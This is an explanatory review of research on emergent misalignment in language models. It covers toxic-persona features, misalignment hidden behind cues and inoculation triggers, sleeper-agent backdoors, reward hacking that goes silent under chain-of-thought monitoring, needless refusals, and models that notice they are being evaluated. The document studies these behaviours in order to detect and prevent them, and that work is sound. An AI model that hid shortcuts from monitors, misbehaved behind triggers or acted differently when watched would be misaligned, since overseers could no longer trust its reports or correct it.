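Researchers have also looked inside models to find out why fine-tuning on bad car advice can lead a model to praise dictators. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. These directions, called features, often correspond to something people can recognize. The team trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text, then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad data.

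Wang and colleagues found ten features, out of 2.1 million, that most strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective one, which they call the toxic persona, responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned versions suppressed the behavior. They think that the model learned many personas in pretraining, and that strengthening a malicious one lowers the training loss by making bad advice more probable, but also makes that persona's other behaviors more probable.

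Such a persona could matter even if the starting rate doesn't because, as with the latent weight, the same rate of misaligned choices could come from a malicious persona or from ordinary mistakes.

The persona's initial weight might not matter much either. Suppose each of 6,000 training examples adds 0.01 to the persona's log odds, for a total of 60. A persona with an initial weight of one in a million starts only 4.6 lower in log odds than one with a weight of one in 10,000, so both would end up dominant. This is a rough picture, since gradient training isn't Bayesian updating, but it shows how a persona could cause the misalignment even if its initial weight predicted almost nothing.

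Some evidence suggests that internal changes appear before misaligned answers do. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on different mixes of correct and incorrect examples. The toxic persona became substantially more active when only 5% of the data was incorrect, although the model still scored 0% for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% incorrect data for health advice and 75% for code. However, the 0% score came from sampled answers to 44 prompts, and the log probabilities of misaligned answers might have risen just as early. The persona's activity was also measured after fine-tuning, so it provides an early warning but not a forecast from the starting model.

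Nadaf looked for the persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training, when the model gave no misaligned answers in 400 samples. Nadaf ran the model on identical responses after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. For each of four subjects, the differences between the activations define a small set of directions, or subspace. These subspaces overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would.

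Nadaf then removed the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The original model was therefore already capable of broad misalignment, even though its measured rate of misaligned answers was zero.

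A serious complication in the removal experiment is that the model also failed to learn the bad advice itself. The intervention may therefore have prevented the model from learning the advice, not just from extending it to other subjects. Removing the subspace after fine-tuning eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, which suggests that the fine-tuned model has other ways to express it, or that removal works less well at that stage. And because Nadaf extracted the subspace from an aligned model, the experiment doesn't show whether pretraining or alignment training created it.

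Nadaf tested one forecast from the original model by calculating how far the first training update would shift it toward misaligned answers on different groups of prompts. The calculated shift correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far the log probabilities later moved on those prompts. But insecure code and the same code in an educational setting gave almost the same pattern across prompts, and the update from harmless chat data pointed slightly more toward misaligned answers than the update from insecure code. The calculation can be used to forecast on which prompts the model will shift most, but it is a poor way to decide which dataset is dangerous.

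Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, traced the effect to particular attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. For each copy, they ranked 368 heads by how strongly each head pushed the activations in a misaligned direction. The same three heads ranked in the top five in all three copies.

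Replacing the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model reduced misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical copy, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports one. Replacing those of random heads from the same layers had much less effect. The test used only nine prompts, and substantial misalignment remained in the medical copy.

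Haseeb and Tahir also compared the log probabilities of fixed misaligned and aligned answers. On ten pairs that they hadn't used to find the heads, fine-tuning raised the average log probability per token of the misaligned answers by about 0.29 relative to the aligned ones. Each token of a misaligned answer became about 1.3 times as likely in relative terms. The shift was almost identical in the three copies, but on a larger set of prompts, the financial copy gave misaligned answers 34.5% of the time and the other two about 27%. They warn that comparing log probabilities doesn't directly estimate how often a model will generate misaligned answers. The comparison has the same weakness as other measures based on fixed answers, and these answers all came from the medical copy.

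These internal studies are better at explaining how a given model becomes misaligned than at predicting which models will. A persona would be useful for comparing models only if its strength before fine-tuning differed between them and those differences matched the misalignment seen afterward. The studies by Nadaf and by Haseeb and Tahir each started from a single model, so neither could test this.

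### What a single rate leaves out

A starting rate may also predict poorly because the outcome combines different behaviors. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviors separately, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous advice. They excluded questions on the subject of the training data. They also measured the usual overall rate on Betley and colleagues' eight questions.

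The overall rate predicted the total amount of change well (rank correlation 0.84), but it predicted which behaviors had changed much less well. In 68% of the 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical overall rates, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible rate). The largest difference was most often in deception.

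Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code gave an overall rate of 0.00 but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Training on one set of flawed math answers also gave an overall rate of 0.00 but shifted deception by 0.31. Schreiber and Goldstein's count of two models in 12 may also miss such changes, because it depends on one average alignment score. In their study, 13 training runs on code made models less truthful on a separate test, but only seven significantly lowered the alignment score.

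The two studies seem to disagree about whether larger models show more emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that they do, with a correlation of 0.67, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship. But the largest model in the second study had 70 billion parameters, and the consistent cases in the first both had more than 200 billion. Some of the differences between models may also have causes other than alignment. The most affected model, Ministral-3-14B, lost nearly seven percentage points of general ability. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, possibly because the added LoRA weights don't reach much of its unusual architecture.

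Domingues and colleagues measure change differently from the other studies, by dividing each rise by the room left above the starting rate:

shift = (final rate − starting rate) / (1 − starting rate)

A rise from 10% to 30% gives a shift of 0.22, while a rise from 60% to 80% gives 0.50. Deception had starting rates of 46% to 70%, so its shifts look large compared with the underlying changes. In Gemma-4-31B, a deception shift of 0.425 corresponds to a rise of only about 13 to 23 percentage points. For the same raw rise, this score makes a high starting rate look like a risk factor. But when models end at similar rates, scoring the gain makes a high starting rate look protective, because models that started higher gained less.

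## Low average rates that hide high rates in some contexts

A model can give almost no misaligned answers on a standard test and still misbehave on over a fifth of the same questions once a system prompt asks for a particular answer format. This can happen because an average over test prompts weights each context by how often it appears:

average failure rate = sum over contexts of (share of prompts × failure rate in that context)

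Suppose one prompt in 100,000 comes from a context in which the model fails half the time. That context adds 0.00001 × 0.5, or 0.0005 percentage points, to the average failure rate. If the model fails on 0.1% of all other prompts, the average rises only to 0.1005%. Even if we knew the 0.1% exactly, we would need about 160 million answers to detect the rise at two standard errors.

Failure rates also varied between prompts in the forecasts from repeated sampling, but here the failing prompts share a feature that may be far more common in use than in the test. For example, a company that builds a product on the model may put the same system prompt before every request. If that system prompt has this feature, the company's customers see a failure rate of 50%, regardless of the average the developer measured.

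### Remedies that left misalignment behind a cue

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and other models on flawed data and tried to prevent or undo the resulting emergent misalignment. To look for contexts where misalignment remained, they asked the eight questions from the original insecure-code study, each 100 times in its usual form and 100 times with a cue that resembled the training data. They call a model conditionally misaligned if it gives misaligned answers only with the cue.

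One remedy is to dilute the flawed data with good data. Dubiński and colleagues tried this with recipes in which every fish dish contained a poison and every other dish was safe. They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, and there the cue was a system prompt that told the model to write its answer inside a Python string. In another experiment, they trained on the conversations after the code instead of alongside it. Finally, they retested the original study's control experiment, which presents the insecure code as teaching material.

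| Remedy | Model | Cue | Misaligned without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% safe recipes, 20% poisoned fish recipes | GPT-4o | Question mentions the sea, seafood or fishing | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| 80% helpful conversations, 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 80% helpful conversations, 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Answer as a Python string | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
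| 10,000 helpful conversations after insecure code | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | About 0.04% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code presented as teaching material | GPT-4.1 | Question presented as teaching material | Near zero | 7.1% |

The code mixtures are the most striking case. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but with the cue the rate was 25.0%. Betley and colleagues had measured 20% on the ordinary questions after training with no good data. The misaligned answers given with the cue included the same harmful advice and extreme views as in ordinary emergent misalignment, and weren't about code.

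The result for corrective training is less alarming than the tenfold ratio suggests. Three training runs with 100 answers to each of eight questions make 2,400 answers, so 0.41% is about ten misaligned answers and a tenth of that is about one. Since the same cue had a large effect on the model trained on 90% insecure code, the 10,000 corrective examples probably removed most of the conditional misalignment too, though they removed less of it than the ordinary questions alone would suggest.

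Not every remedy hid the problem in every model. GPT-4o's misalignment rate was only 0.3% when the teaching-material cue was present. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to some ordinary questions when only 10% of its recipes were poisoned, so a standard test would have caught the problem.

Another remedy, which Anthropic has used in training Claude, is inoculation prompting. It adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behavior, so that the model is less likely to behave that way when the instruction is absent. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under a system prompt that described it as a malicious, evil assistant. Afterward, the model gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts that told it to be honest or to seek the truth. The same prompts did not bring out misaligned answers in the original GPT-4.1 or in a copy trained on secure code.

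The side effect was even larger with a dataset that contained 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, among 3,000 ordinary examples. Models trained on it without inoculation named themselves as Hitler 31% of the time when a question asked for that format. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, and the rate was at most 1% in seven of them. But the instruction had become a trigger, and the rate was close to 100% when it was back in the system prompt. Models trained without the instruction never named themselves as Hitler under that prompt. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also triggered the behavior in some of the inoculated models. With a different inoculation instruction, only prompts close to it in wording or meaning triggered the behavior.

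Conditions closer to real training reduced the problem. When GPT-4.1 was trained on wrong trivia answers it had written itself, 11.6% of its answers under the training instruction were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the trivia answers. Prompts that only resembled the instruction no longer had any effect. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training answers included written reasoning. Removing the reasoning from those answers raised the rate only to 6.3%, so most of the drop came from something else, perhaps the answers' format. Dubiński and colleagues did not test full reinforcement learning, where Anthropic uses inoculation.

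### Triggers that nobody planted

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues showed that a model can hide bad behavior behind a trigger. They deliberately trained models to act maliciously whenever the trigger appeared in the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues recount that this behavior could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts chosen to make it fail. Lasnier and colleagues later offered a possible reason. They found that triggers for switching languages work largely through attention heads the model already uses to control its output language, so there is no separate mechanism to remove.

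The remedies above created triggers by accident. The flawed examples shared a feature that the good examples lacked, and the models learned to misbehave when that feature was present. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that the good examples can even cause the trigger to form.

The main experiment by Clarke and colleagues uses the earlier finding that a model's habits can pass to a copy of itself through apparently meaningless text. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A copy trained on these lists never answered in German, even after many more training steps. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on both sets answered in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

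They explain this with a simple regression model. In the 5,000 lists, the task and the name always occur together, so either could account for the German, and attributing it to the task requires a smaller change to the model. Lists without the name or the German instruction rule out that explanation. The share of the behavior that carries over to new prompts containing the trigger is then:

share = 1 / (1 + c/n₁ + c/(a + q × n₂))

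Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flawed and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean tasks are to the flawed ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to attributing the behavior to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With a at 50 and c at 1,500, 5,000 flawed examples alone give a share of 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises it to 76%, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. Clarke and colleagues chose these constants for illustration, so the closeness of 76% to 72.0% isn't evidence for the formula. The formula does reproduce the general shape of their results, except that enough flawed examples can sometimes create the trigger without any clean ones.

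The effect also appeared with misalignment, though it was much smaller. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on answers that gamed a grading rule, under an inoculation prompt. When the training data contained only these flawed answers, 6.7% of the model's answers under that prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When 20% of the data was flawed and the rest was normal answers under an ordinary assistant prompt, the rate under the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7%. The rate under the assistant prompt was 4.5%, about the same as before training. There were only three runs per setting, and each was measured at the point where its rate under the inoculation prompt was highest. This exaggerates the gap between the two prompts, but the runs with only flawed data were measured the same way. A developer who tested the flawed data by itself would have had little warning of the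 higher rate it produced in a mixture.

### Training that lowers the measure but not the behavior

A test that misses a trigger can still measure the rate accurately for the prompts it contains. Training can also make misbehavior harder to detect, in which case the measured rate is too low even for those prompts.

Hidden high rates are a particular risk when developers monitor a reasoning model by reading what it writes before it answers. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analyzed a training run that put direct pressure on the written reasoning, and looked for reward hacking, in which a model takes shortcuts to a high score instead of doing the task properly. During training, terms related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with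 shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the final 126, so the number it took silently rose from 11 to 46. A monitor that caught every mentioned shortcut and no others would have shown a 10% improvement, even though the model was taking 26% more shortcuts. Counting suspicious words would have shown a 61% improvement.

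In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning to remove this pressure, and the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the pressure caused the silence, but it comes from one small run that was not part of any production model. Google could detect the increase because it also examined the solutions. Testing on a wider range of prompts would not have helped if the monitor still read only the reasoning.

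The size of the error may also be unpredictable. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) compares training runs that differed only in their random seed. Among runs with the same low monitor score, some contained few shortcuts and others consisted almost entirely of them. A developer therefore couldn't correct the score with a fixed factor.

Training against a monitor doesn't always fail this way. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, found that a modest amount of this training produced agents that were more capable and better aligned. But the score alone was not enough to distinguish this outcome from a hidden failure, because it would have fallen in either case.

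### Testing in more contexts

Testing more contexts can reveal high failure rates that a low average hides, and it takes few answers per context when the hidden rate is high. GPT-4o failed 22.3% of the time with the Python cue. At that rate, 12 answers have a 95% chance of including at least one failure, so a tester could cover 1,000 such contexts with 12,000 answers. At a rate of 0.41%, the same chance would require about 730 answers per context, or 730,000 in total.

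Choosing which contexts to test is harder. Dubiński and colleagues argue that a tester who doesn't know what the flawed training data looked like is unlikely to guess the cue, and that trying every possible cue may be impractical. They describe one case, however, in which a broader test worked. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave safety training to models that had learned to exploit flaws in their training tasks. Misalignment disappeared from tests that resembled chat, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent. A developer would know to test both of these broad kinds of use.

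A tester may not need the exact cue to elicit the behavior. Every coding context that Dubiński and colleagues tried made their code-trained models more misaligned. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, a system prompt that only resembled the inoculation prompt drew misaligned answers 9.5% of the time, compared with 15.7% for the exact prompt. But some triggers are much narrower. The model that answered Michael in German never answered anyone else in German.

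An automated search can look for contexts no one has thought of. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) built one called SURF in *Chunky Post-Training*. The tester describes a failure, such as wrongly contradicting the user, but not what causes it. SURF then combines prompt features, such as a subject or a style of question, and has a language model write prompts with those features. A judge scores the target model's answers, and the next round favors features of the prompts whose answers scored worst.

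Murray and colleagues' search found failures in all the leading late-2025 models they tested. For example, when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the right answer was 13. In a search for needless refusals, all 75 final prompts for GPT-5.1 led to a needless refusal, compared with 1% of those for Claude Opus 4.5. In most of the searches, the worst prompts still caused failures tens of percent of the time on average after rewording, so these weren't one-off mistakes. Murray and colleagues also traced many failures in Tülu 3, whose training data is public, to accidental patterns in that data.

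These failures are mostly nuisances rather than misalignment, and the search is easier when prompts near the right context already fail a little. Its first round has about 5,400 prompts across 15 parallel searches. If only one prompt in 100,000 landed in a context, the first round would have a 5% chance of finding it, and if it missed, later rounds would have no failures there to build on. A more demanding test would be to run SURF on Dubiński and colleagues' models without revealing the cues and count how many it found.

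SURF also can't show how common a context is, because it concentrates on prompts that fail. Replaying real conversations can show this, since each context appears about as often as it does in use. Williams and colleagues found that an audit of such replays would have revealed before release that GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator, even though nobody had designed a test for it. But the context in the worked example would add only 0.0005% to the overall rate, a sixth of their 0.003% detection threshold. In 700,000 replies, that context would appear about seven times and cause three or four failures.

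The data also excludes some of the sources where unusual contexts are most likely. It covers ChatGPT conversations but leaves out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and requests sent to the model by other companies' software. A system prompt that demands answers as Python strings would usually be in one of those software requests. Companies could replay their own traffic in the same way, and a context that is rare overall might make up most of their requests.

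A wider range of tests also can't reveal behavior that a model shows only when it believes it is in real use. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of some alignment tests.
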